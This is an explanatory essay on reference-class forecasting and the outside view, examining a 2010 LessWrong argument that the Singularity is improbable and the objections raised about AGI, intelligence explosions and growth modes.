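# The Outside View and the Singularity: What Past Predictions Imply About an Unprecedented Technology

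## What are the outside view and the Singularity?

The outside view is a way of estimating how likely something is, or how long it will take, by looking at how similar cases turned out and setting aside the details of the present case. The Singularity is a sudden and very large acceleration of technology or growth, which most people who expect it think will come from machine intelligence. In 2010, an author writing as taw on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, used the outside view to argue that the Singularity has almost no chance of happening because every past belief in the coming of a new world has failed. To judge that argument, readers need to know where the outside view has worked and which of several events the word "Singularity" refers to.

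### The terms, and a novel

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction between the two ways of forecasting in the late 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, took the case of a publisher who has to forecast the sales of a new novel. The publisher knows some things about this particular book: its author, its style, its plot. A forecast that reasons from those is an inside view. The publisher also knows something about how novels sell in general, and a forecast that starts there is an outside view. (Kahneman and Tversky's own words were "internal" and "external" approach.)

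The reference class is the set of books that the publisher treats as similar to the new one. The base rate is the share of those books that had a given outcome. If one comparable novel in twenty sold more than 15,000 copies, the base rate for passing 15,000 is 5 percent.

Deciding which books are comparable takes judgment. Kahneman and Tversky considered books by the same author, books on the same topic, and all hard-cover novels. The broadest class has the most data, but its members may have little in common with the new book. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, yet the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise, but they gave no general rule. One event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the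 reference class problem.

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a stated body of evidence. The publisher might use the 5 percent base rate as a prior and raise it after reading the manuscript. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that base rates and priors are still different. A base rate is a kind of data, whereas "prior" refers only to the order in which information arrives. If the publisher read the manuscript before seeing any sales figures, the prior would come from the manuscript. People can also hold priors about things that have no past cases.

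Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class, takes the expert's intuitive estimate, and then moves that estimate back towards the average according to how well such intuitions usually predict:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the predictions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect. In their worked example, an expert guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The expert expects to pick the better seller in 80 percent of pairs of manuscripts, so ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the expert's hunches had no predictive value, the right forecast for every manuscript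 would be the average of 4,000, which is the pure outside view.

A forecaster who works this way will rarely predict an outcome more extreme than any seen before. Kahneman and Tversky raised this objection themselves but accepted the limitation, because a fallible judge can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many ordinary ones as exceptional. Accepting it makes sense for a publisher with many manuscripts to judge. It makes less clear sense for a single question about the Singularity, which would be exceptional by definition.

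### Where the method earned its reputation

The best evidence for the outside view concerns plans. Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. They attributed it to people forecasting from the parts of the plan. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each of these problems is unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Someone who asks how long similar buildings usually take does not have to list the problems, because past durations already include the delays they caused.

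Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the idea in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by asking 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all near the end of their honours theses, to predict as accurately as they could the day they would hand in their thesis. On average, they predicted it would take 34 days. Those who finished took 55 days on average, and four had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

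Smaller tasks showed the same pattern. In one study, students named jobs they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or repairing a bicycle. In another, every student had the same computer assignment, which took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks.

| Task, from Buehler and colleagues | Predicted days (average) | Actual days (average) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
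| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School tasks of the student's choice | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks of the student's choice | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Computer assignment, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Computer assignment, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Computer assignment, after linking past work to it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

When asked about earlier assignments, the students said they typically finished about a day before the deadline, but most then predicted they would finish the new one much earlier. When Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting, 71 percent of the thoughts were plans for the task and 7 percent were about past experience. Recalling the past made little difference by itself. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe a plausible way they would end up finishing the new assignment at their usual time.

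That last result supports the outside view less than it may seem to. The forecasts missed by about two days on average in all three groups, so linking the past to the task removed the bias in the forecasts without making them more accurate. Students who copied their usual finishing time would have been far too pessimistic, so some of their optimism about this assignment was justified.

*Planning Fallacy* (Yudkowsky 2007) made two later experiments by Buehler's group well known among LessWrong readers. In one, students gave the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13 percent finished by their 50 percent date, 19 percent by their 75 percent date, and 45 percent by their 99 percent date. In the other, people who had to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than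 a week before Christmas. People who only named a date expected on average to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the extra detail made the forecasts worse and had no visible effect on when people finished.

The method entered official practice in construction. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which the UK Department for Transport put into its guidance in 2004. Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) that the American Planning Association endorsed it a year later. The procedure is to collect comparable finished projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts to honest optimism and to "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters distort the numbers to get a project approved.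 A forecast based on past results corrects for both without anyone having to establish which one caused the error.

The first practical use of the outside view was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh in October 2004. The promoters expected a cost of £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The reviewers used the record of similar projects to estimate a 50 percent chance that the cost would stay within £357 million and an 80 percent chance that it would stay within £400 million. They said these figures were probably too low, since the project was still at an early stage. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view moved the estimate in the right direction, but even the £400 million figure covered only about a quarter of the overrun.

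One overrun cannot refute an 80 percent forecast, but it shows how much can depend on whether the past projects resemble the new one. Yudkowsky recommended the method for personal plans and some small organisations, and thought it would fail for messes as big as Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. Governments have been more hopeful about the method. HPAC Engineering, a trade magazine, reported that the US Government Accountability Office had adopted Flyvbjerg's method for a $98.5 billion high-speed railway in California.

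Theses, Christmas shopping and tram lines are convenient to forecast because there are plenty of past instances, and the results arrive within days or years, so a forecaster can find out whether the reference class was any good. The errors are also known to lean towards optimism, so the forecaster knows which way to correct. Kahneman and Tversky made a related observation about weather forecasters, whose confidence in their predictions of the next day's temperature closely matched their results. Weather patterns recur, and the forecaster learns the outcome a day later.

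They were much less hopeful about forecasts that lack these advantages. They wrote that the expert has only the particular case to go on when a problem is essentially unique and has little or no useful base-rate data. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. The arrival of a new kind of machine looks much more like the leukaemia cure than the novel.

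Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity as a partial solution. The percentages by which two unrelated products exceeded their development budgets are easier to compare than the costs themselves. Similarly, taw replaces a question about machines, which has no obvious reference class, with a question about how often a certain kind of belief has come true.

### Three claims under one name

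The word "singularity" has had a loose meaning from the start. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, coined the term "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg listed nine meanings, from accelerating change in general to the point at which progress begins to slow down, and complained that writers mix them. Three claims need separate probabilities in this report.

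One claim is that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. People who treat the arrival of such machines as a break in history usually start from Vinge's essay. Vinge was writing about superhuman intelligence, a higher bar than AGI, and thought that people living before it arrived could not predict what would come after.

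The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

The remaining claim is about the economy. Around 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and asked whether a much faster mode might come next. In this sense, the Singularity is a change in the doubling time of world output, and AI is not part of the definition.

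AGI could arrive without an explosion. A simple equation that Sandberg discusses, originally for the growth of knowledge, shows what the issue turns on:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

X is the level of knowledge or capability, X′ is the speed at which it rises, g is a positive constant, and φ measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. Dividing by X gives the proportional growth rate, g · X^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, that rate falls as capability rises, because each gain makes the next one proportionally harder to get. If φ is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate keeps rising and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg takes this as a sign that the model stops applying before then. This is a very crude model of AI improving AI. But a machine that matches human ability is compatible with any value of φ, so we could know that AGI will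 exist without knowing whether an explosion will follow.

Growth could also speed up without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied, as software can. Many copies of a human-level worker might be enough, even if no machine ever designed a smarter successor. The economy has also changed its growth mode before without AI. Conversely, Sandberg notes that a singularity may be local, a leap in the abilities of one system or a small group, and such a leap need not show up in world output right away.

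Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone sees an 80 percent chance of AGI by some date and, if AGI arrives, a 25 percent chance of an intelligence explosion by that same date. An explosion in Good's sense takes machines past the human level, so it cannot happen without AGI, and its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent. This person can consistently be fairly confident of AGI and fairly doubtful of the explosion. A faster growth mode could begin without AGI, so its probability must include both cases. If its chance is 30 percent with AGI and 5 percent without, its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 25 percent.

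The base rate for one claim does not apply to the others either. AGI fits most naturally among technologies that people predicted in advance, and a new growth mode fits among earlier accelerations of the economy. An explosion of self-improving intelligence has no obvious precedent. taw's reference class is beliefs that a new world is coming, so a low success rate there counts more directly against the explosion and the growth mode than against the building of AGI.

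## How does the argument arrive at a success rate of zero?

taw made the argument in a few paragraphs titled *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, and other LessWrong users replied with about 150 comments. Many people on the forum thought the Singularity was highly likely or even nearly certain. taw could not see how they squared that with the outside view.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

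1. The results of similar past cases are a more reliable guide than reasoning about the particulars of the present case.
2. Belief in the Singularity is a belief in the coming of a new world.
3. People have held a huge number of such beliefs, and not one has come true.
4. The probability of the Singularity is therefore very low.

The success rate of zero describes past beliefs. From it, taw concludes only that the chance of success is "very low". How low it should be depends on the number of past failures and on what someone assumed before counting them.

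taw also put the Singularity and related ideas into two other classes. One is belief in almost omnipotent beings, good or evil, which taw again scored at zero. The other is predictions based on technology that "isn't even remotely here". For these, taw allowed a success rate that might be above zero but was still tiny. The post made the same case against cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. taw classed cryonics with all the other things that have promised eternal or very long life.

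The class about remote technology was the easiest for critics to accept. One commenter argued that the outside view is mainly useful for correcting people who have reasoned in detail and become overconfident, so the reference class should consist of people who reasoned in detail. That rules out religious promises of eternal life but includes forecasts of distant technology. However, technologies can leave this class. Software that holds a conversation or writes a working program was remote in 2010 and is in daily use now, so AGI fits the class much less well than it did when taw wrote.

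taw gave readers three ways to respond. They could accept the very low probability, as taw did. They could name a convincing reference class in which things like the Singularity are highly probable, which taw doubted anyone would manage. Or they could argue that in some situations the outside view is spectacularly wrong, the data are too poor for precise predictions, and people can somehow predict reliably anyway.

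The request for a class with a high success rate is too demanding, because someone who gives the Singularity a 10 percent chance only needs a good class in which about one prediction in ten came true. One commenter made this point about cryonics. If someone gives it a 5 percent chance, a critic who appeals to the outside view has to show that clearly fewer than 5 percent of similar forecasts succeeded. Nobody in the discussion had the data to show that.

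### How far the outside view can be trusted

taw conceded that the inside view might give the right answer when the data are precise, but expected the outside view to come close even then. In the comments, taw went further and wrote that the inside view by definition comes with no evidence that it is free of systematic bias. Another commenter disagreed: if reasoning about particulars has worked on a kind of problem before, that record is a reason to use it again. Eclipses are a good example. Astronomers predict them from the orbits of the Earth and the moon, which is an inside view, and they would do much worse if they only looked up how often eclipses occur.

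A commenter called Roko suggested that reference classes work because things that share visible features also tend to share hidden ones, and the hidden features determine the outcome. Roko added that a simple boundary around the class makes it harder for forecasters to fool themselves. On this account, a class is useful only to the extent that its visible feature correlates with whatever causes the outcome. The visible feature of taw's class for cryonics is a promise of very long life. Cryonics looks better if we group it with medical treatments that have an accepted scientific theory behind them.

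Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the forum's main writers, thought the method worked well only when the forecaster has about a dozen past cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Christmas shopping meets those conditions. He regarded forecasts of the far future from past beliefs as arguments by analogy, and developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A later LessWrong post, *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that people now use the term for many different kinds of reasoning and that its meaning "has expanded too much". This matters for the first premise because the good results with theses and building projects came from people who had a list of finished cases with known outcomes, and taw had no such list.

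The best defence of the premise over longer periods came from a commenter called Larks. People have often had detailed reasons to expect that a shortage, such as of coal in the 1890s or food in the 1960s, would stop economic growth. Someone who ignored those details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have predicted growth of 2 or 3 percent a year and been right. Larks added that each recession looks like the end of capitalism while it is happening, and that commentators keep announcing that one party has won power for good.

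Yudkowsky agreed that these were successes for the outside view but suspected that they were cherry-picked, because in each case things turned out as they had before. He asked what someone using the same method would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet. Larks replied that none of these had disturbed the larger trends. Aircraft did not raise the economy's growth rate, and the end of the Cold War did not bring world peace. On this reading, the outside view is compatible with unprecedented events but implies that they will not change very much. Larks admitted that the Industrial Revolution might be a better counterexample, though it was "hardly one event".

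### The Industrial Revolution as a new world

Several commenters had the Industrial Revolution in mind as a counterexample, since it is the strongest candidate for an event after the invention of farming that produced a new world. An essay on why Rome never industrialised, in the history series *Collections* (2022), calls industrialisation probably the second radical change in how humans produce things, after farming. Agrarian economies could grow modestly, but the Industrial Revolution gave people new sources of energy and far more power to use. The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), arguing that the Singularity has already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. It made technology grow exponentially and unpredictably, disoriented people and reorganised their societies, and by Shalizi's reckoning was over by the end of 1918.

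taw answered examples of past transformation by saying that they were "slow gradual changes over time". That is a fair reply if "Singularity" means a leap that takes days or months. It is a poor reply if the word means a new growth mode, because the Industrial Revolution is the standard example of one. Another commenter, CronoDAS, defended taw by listing things that have not changed: people still eat staple grains, marry, live under governments, fight each other and die of infectious diseases. But much of that list could also stay true if the economy began to double every few years.

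The argument works only if "a new world" means the same thing in the second premise as in the third, but to get zero, taw needs a broad meaning when admitting the Singularity to the class and a narrow one when counting successes. If the phrase means paradise or the end of days, every past prediction has failed, but neither a faster growth mode nor AGI belongs in the class. If it means a very large change in how people live, the Singularity belongs, but new worlds have come at least twice.

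taw can still point out that the class contains beliefs. The Industrial Revolution breaks the record only if somebody predicted it, and the evidence for that is thin. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens came closest. In the 1670s Huygens designed an engine driven by gunpowder, and in 1673 wrote about what a light, portable source of power could do for transport, industry and construction. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine about forty years later. The English friar Roger Bacon described self-moving vehicles and flying machines around 1260, but Bacon thought that inventors had already built them, so this was hardly a prediction. Even in the late eighteenth century, people who saw that the steam engine was important, such as the physician Erasmus Darwin, mostly expected it to change transport. None of them seems to have foreseen how much society would change.

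The economist Thomas Malthus missed this change while reasoning much as taw does. Writing as it began, he argued that population growth would keep most people poor. The *Mother Jones* article *Yes Luddites Were Wrong So Was Thomas Malthus* (2013) reconstructs why this seemed safe: the plough, the printing press and the cotton gin had not made ordinary life better, so there seemed little reason to expect the next machine to do so. Mechanical power turned out to be different. The article concludes that a record of false alarms should make us cautious but is only the start of an argument. Malthus is a single case, and the same reasoning would have been right in almost any earlier century, but it failed on the one occasion in those centuries when the answer mattered most.

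So the third premise may be true, or nearly true, of predictions. One commenter thought even that was too strong, because people with vision had foreseen the internet and worked to bring it about. The larger problem is that nobody had counted how often such predictions came true. In 2005, a participant in an email discussion titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* proposed collecting cases in which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. Researchers could then work out how many of those events came about, how long they took, and which features of a prediction were associated with success. Another participant refused to call this an outside view, arguing that a forecaster cannot make up a reference class when none is obvious. taw's 0 percent did not come from such a study, although it reads as if it did.

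Without a written list, successes can also drop out of the class unnoticed. Once a prediction comes true, people soon think of it as ordinary foresight rather than prophecy. taw similarly dismissed predictions of the Soviet Union's fall, writing that nobody had predicted it apart from the "background noise" of people who predict such things every year. Michael Vassar, another commenter, asked what objective source taw had used to decide who counted as noise.

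### Powered flight and perpetual motion

Yudkowsky summed up taw's view as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time", and brought up the Wright brothers. Before 1903, every attempt at powered heavier-than-air flight had failed, so someone applying taw's method to those attempts would have given the Wrights almost no chance. Other commenters pointed out that the method would count against every new technology, because earlier attempts either don't exist or all failed, yet new technologies keep arriving. One commenter observed that nobody had ever mass-produced processors with 16-nanometre features. Chipmakers were producing them in volume by the middle of the decade.

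taw rejected Yudkowsky's summary. Highly unusual things do happen, taw replied, but people can rarely predict them, even though they look inevitable afterwards. The Soviet collapse was taw's example, and the discussion of it went mostly in taw's favour. A commenter called MatthewB recalled that everyone he knew in the intelligence world in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union ten years at most. Robin Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this. MatthewB made enquiries and came back with plenty of anecdotes but only two firm predictions, one of which was partly after the fact. Some of the analysts who later quoted their own foresight had also predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the West.

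This makes taw's claim more modest and easier to defend. Suppose that out of 1,000 bold proposals, ten will work. A forecaster who gives each one a 1 percent chance is calibrated and will be surprised ten times. Patrissimo, another commenter, defended taw similarly, arguing that if we think only of the Wright brothers, we forget all the smart people who promised amazing things that never came.

Even if each attempt has a low chance of success, the chance that somebody eventually succeeds can be high. If each attempt at flight has a 1 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. taw's conclusion is about whether the Singularity will happen at all, but the failure rate of individual prophecies is most directly evidence about whether a particular one will come true. The chance per attempt can also change.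 One commenter argued that each new invention makes others possible, so old failures become less relevant over time. Most successful technologies had a long run of failures just before they worked.

CronoDAS used perpetual motion to ask whether a forecaster can do better than give every unproven idea the same low chance of success. People have also tried and failed for centuries to achieve perpetual motion, and expecting more failure is clearly right. Another commenter answered that we reject perpetual motion because we have independent reasons to think it impossible, not because nobody has managed it. Yudkowsky took this as support for the claim that people could have told flying machines apart from perpetual motion machines without hindsight, and CronoDAS conceded that birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

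The history of perpetual motion supports taw more than that exchange suggests. Invention & Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion* recounts that scientists had widely accepted for centuries that it was impossible before they had a theory to explain why. When physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, they took the impossibility as an axiom drawn from experience. Statistical mechanics gave the laws a theoretical basis only later in the century. So for a long time the case against perpetual motion rested mostly on the record of failure, and it led people to the right answer. The theory added a reason that covers every possible design, including those nobody has tried.

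Nobody has found a comparable law against the Singularity, and human brains show that AGI is possible, as birds did for flight. Brains are made of ordinary matter, so matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence. One commenter added that humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible. The existence of brains doesn't show that people will build AGI, though, and another commenter doubted that everything people want and physics permits eventually happens. An intelligence explosion has weaker support, because no existing mind has quickly designed a series of better ones.

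### What the failure of prophets shows

The most important gap in the argument is between the second and third premises and the conclusion. Those premises are about how often a kind of belief has come true, whereas the conclusion is about whether an event will happen. The two can differ greatly. For example, a total solar eclipse is visible from any given town only once every few centuries, but astronomers' predictions of eclipses almost always come true. The reverse can hold for prophecies of a new world, which may have rarely come true even if the event itself is likely.

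Suppose that in each of twenty centuries, 100 prophets announce that a new world will arrive before the century ends, and all of them expect some kind of divine kingdom. In one of those centuries, people invent the steam engine and transform the economy, but no prophet had described anything like it. The prophets' success rate is 0 out of 2,000, even though a very large change in how people live occurred in 1 century out of 20. A forecaster who used the prophets' success rate to estimate the chance of another transformation would be far too confident that none would come.

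The example also shows that counting each failed prophecy separately overstates the evidence. The 100 failures in an ordinary century amount to one observation, that nothing transformed the world in those hundred years. That observation is some evidence that transformations are rare, but it is the same evidence whether there were 1,000 prophets or none. In the comments, taw acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that past cases are almost never close to independent and that this makes exact figures very difficult to work out.

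What if prophets would predict a new world whatever the facts? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. Write E for the event and B for the existence of many people who believe in it. Then:

odds of E given B = prior odds of E × P(B given E) / P(B given not E)

If people are equally likely to believe a new world is coming whether or not one is, the fraction equals 1 and their belief is not evidence either way, so a prior of 2 percent stays at 2 percent. The probability would fall below 2 percent only if people were less likely to believe in a new world when one is coming than when none is, and nothing in the history of failed prophecy suggests that. If they were twice as likely to believe in it when one is coming, the probability would rise to about 4 percent.

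Taw's class is therefore a good reason to give little weight to how confident believers are or how many of them there are, but it cannot supply the prior. That has to come from something else, such as the history of large economic changes or the record of technologies that people tried to build. One commenter distinguished predictions from inventions, saying that taw had asked for classes of predictions and that it is easy to believe in penicillin once someone has invented it. But people can also invent penicillin without having predicted it.

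### The argument at its strongest

Taw's argument is therefore strongest as an explanation of why people believe, without the claim of a zero success rate. Expectations of transformative AI resemble older prophecies. In both, people expect a total change within their lifetimes that ends in either salvation or doom. One commenter on taw's post thought that most people have a strong need to believe in godlike beings and life after death, and that they treat "not impossible" as if it meant "highly likely". If the same need produces belief in the Singularity, believers will find the arguments for it more convincing than they should. Outsiders should allow for this bias before accepting a clever argument that they cannot fault.

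Another commenter saw a difference between the two groups, since people who hope for a good Singularity often also take the risk of human extinction seriously and try to analyse their uncertainty. The concern with extinction is weak evidence of a difference, because prophets have always predicted doom too. Analysing uncertainty would be stronger evidence, if they really do it. A prophet whose date passes usually sets another. Forecasters whose beliefs depend on evidence would lower their estimates if machines stopped improving and raise them if machines improved faster than expected, so for them the fraction in Bayes' rule would be greater than 1.

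Sceptics also have a version of the argument that does not mention prophets. The LessWrong post *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* held that reference classes seem to favour a future much like the present, while admitting that this was far from a textbook use of the method. A commenter asked why the post had mentioned the invention of farming but left out the Industrial Revolution. People now often shorten this outlook to "nothing ever happens", which is false literally but much more plausible as a claim about trends. Larks argued something similar, that surprising things happen all the time but rarely push growth or other large trends off course. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden jump in economic growth, but a much weaker one against AGI, because the steady improvement of AI is itself a trend, and people who bet on trends would expect it to continue.

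## Which reference class is the right one?

taw put the Singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, but it belongs to other classes too, and those have other success rates. Philosophers had been looking for a way to choose between such classes for more than a century before taw's post, and they still have no rule that works in every case.

### John Smith's many classes

In 1876 the logician John Venn pointed out that every thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith's chances look better if we judge by records of fifty-year-old Englishmen than by records of people with consumption. We could use only records of fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption, then narrow the class further by town, occupation and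 family history, until Smith is its only member and nobody knows yet whether he will reach sixty-one.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Sometimes a person belongs to two classes with different rates, and there are no data on people who belong to both. Reichenbach thought that no formula could settle such a case and that the only solution was to collect data on the overlap. A doctor could do that for John Smith by finding more patients who belong to both classes. For the Singularity, the overlap might be prophesied new worlds that also sped up the economy, but there are hardly any of these and nobody can find more.

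A more recent proposal is to match cases only on features that affect the outcome. An estate agent pricing a house should compare it with houses that have a similar number of bathrooms, because that affects the price, but can ignore the colour of the owner's eyes. But the agent knows which features matter from thousands of past sales. We have no such record from which to learn which features of a predicted transformation affect whether it happens.

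In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that some version of every major interpretation of probability has this problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. The affected versions include all those informative enough to guide decisions. If probability is defined by counting equally likely possibilities, someone must decide how to divide the possibilities up. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, someone must specify the set-up. If it is a person's degree of belief, the problem goes away only when the theory allows any consistent set of beliefs, and such a theory gives no guidance about what to expect. Requiring beliefs to match something, such as an observed frequency, brings the problem back.

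Hájek also split the problem into two questions. The first is what *the* probability of Smith's survival is. Hájek answered that there is no such number, because every probability is conditional on something. Smith's chance given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman can differ from his chance given that he has consumption without either being wrong. The second is which of these numbers Smith's insurer should use, and Hájek conceded that this question remains. Similarly, taw's zero could be an accurate success rate for one class and a much higher figure accurate for another, and someone deciding whether to prepare for the Singularity would still have to choose between them.

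Uniqueness alone is a poor reason to give up on forecasting an event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities. Others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on how we define the reference class. Their chapter describes several ways to make forecasts of political events more accurate. But those forecasts can be scored within a few years, and most forecasts of the Singularity cannot.

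### Four classes for the Singularity

taw's class, prophecies of a new world, implies that there will almost certainly be no Singularity.

Robin Hanson's reference class consists of jumps in the rate of growth. In a 2008 post quoted in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson counted perhaps four, brought about by animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and suggested that another might already be overdue. This class is the obvious answer to taw's challenge to name one in which something like the Singularity is likely. But it includes only jumps that happened, so it has no success rate in taw's sense. We can learn from it only how big the jumps were and how far apart.

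A third class contains the goals of established sciences, the things a serious research field is openly trying to build. The researcher Tom Davidson later used it as one of four classes in a prior for AGI. Scientists have reached only some of these goals, so the class implies an intermediate probability of AGI, which depends on how long and how hard people try. It provides no evidence about what happens after AGI arrives.

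Yudkowsky proposed a reference class of changes in how optimisation happens, where optimisation means any process that produces things that work, such as natural selection or engineering. Its two earlier members are the beginning of life and the point at which human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the size of the second change. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yudkowsky concluded from this class that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. With only two earlier members, though, the class doesn't help predict when the next change will happen.

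Some of the disagreement between these classes disappears once we separate AGI from a new growth mode. But an intelligence explosion fits several classes, because it would be a prophesied new world, a change in how optimisation happens, and probably a speed-up of the economy. Someone can therefore get almost any answer about it by choosing a different class.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He complained that even the outcome would not show who had chosen well, because people would find out which class the event belonged to only after it was over. If a single AI suddenly overtakes everyone, people will say it was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of farming. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will say it was all like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

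To show what a good reference class looks like, Yudkowsky made up a file of student homework with well over a hundred entries. In his example, a student plans to finish an assignment eight days early. The same student planned to finish the last three 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. We can predict that this one will also be about a day early, and ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The forecaster doesn't need to understand the process that produced the earlier results, because the same process will produce the next one. His test for a reference class is therefore whether the new case resembles the old ones at least as much as they resemble each other.

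The test works well for homework, but it is less useful for choosing between the four classes. A class can pass simply because its members differ so much from one another. Animal brains, farming and factories have so little in common that AI may fit in as well as any of them, but we can learn very little about a fifth event from four such different ones. So a forecaster needs both a close resemblance and plenty of cases. Judging resemblance also requires some idea of which features matter. Belief in the Singularity is very like older beliefs in a new world if human wishes produce them all, as one of taw's commenters suspected, but it is unlike any of them if the important feature is whether machines can redesign themselves.

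Yudkowsky's other complaint was about both his opponents' logic and how they treated people who disagreed. The planning experiments justify a forecaster in asking how long a task took last time and then stopping, but Yudkowsky thought that taw and Hanson had stopped there in cases where no experiment supported it. Hanson's 2008 post warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and said that people like inside views because they can show off what they know. This makes anyone who raises a specific argument about AI look vain. Yudkowsky accepted that people sometimes have good reason to stop arguing, such as when replicated experiments have settled the question, but he thought nobody was in that position with self-improving AI.

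Several commenters thought this was unfair. One said that predicting a kind of evidence will be weak is different from refusing to listen to it, and even helps the other side by telling them what would be persuasive. Another pointed out that the case for distrusting detailed reasoning doesn't rest only on evidence about homework. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting world politics, and that experts with one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Tetlock's book, was not surprised that the experts did badly, but he was suspicious of the models' success because someone might have built them after the fact.

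### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky preferred what he called the weak inside view over choosing a reference class. The forecaster considers what would cause the new event and draws only loose conclusions, and only where nearly all the considerations support them. A forecaster could conclude this way that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, but could not give a date or a doubling time.

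Yudkowsky illustrates this with a conversation he had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2001. Kurzweil had a chart of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power roughly every eighteen months. The curve continued smoothly past the point where $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain, to the point where it buys as much as a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that the law would continue because of those minds.

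To Yudkowsky this had things the wrong way round. Human engineers produce Moore's law, so faster engineers should produce a faster one. Suppose computing speed doubles every eighteen months of an engineer's working time, and the engineers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5:

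18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

On this calculation, speed becomes infinite after three years. Yudkowsky believed only the direction of this result, not the figure, since chips would reach physical limits first and some work can't be sped up by thinking faster. In his extreme case, minds run a million times faster than ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. They would be unlikely to still need eighteen months to design the next chip.

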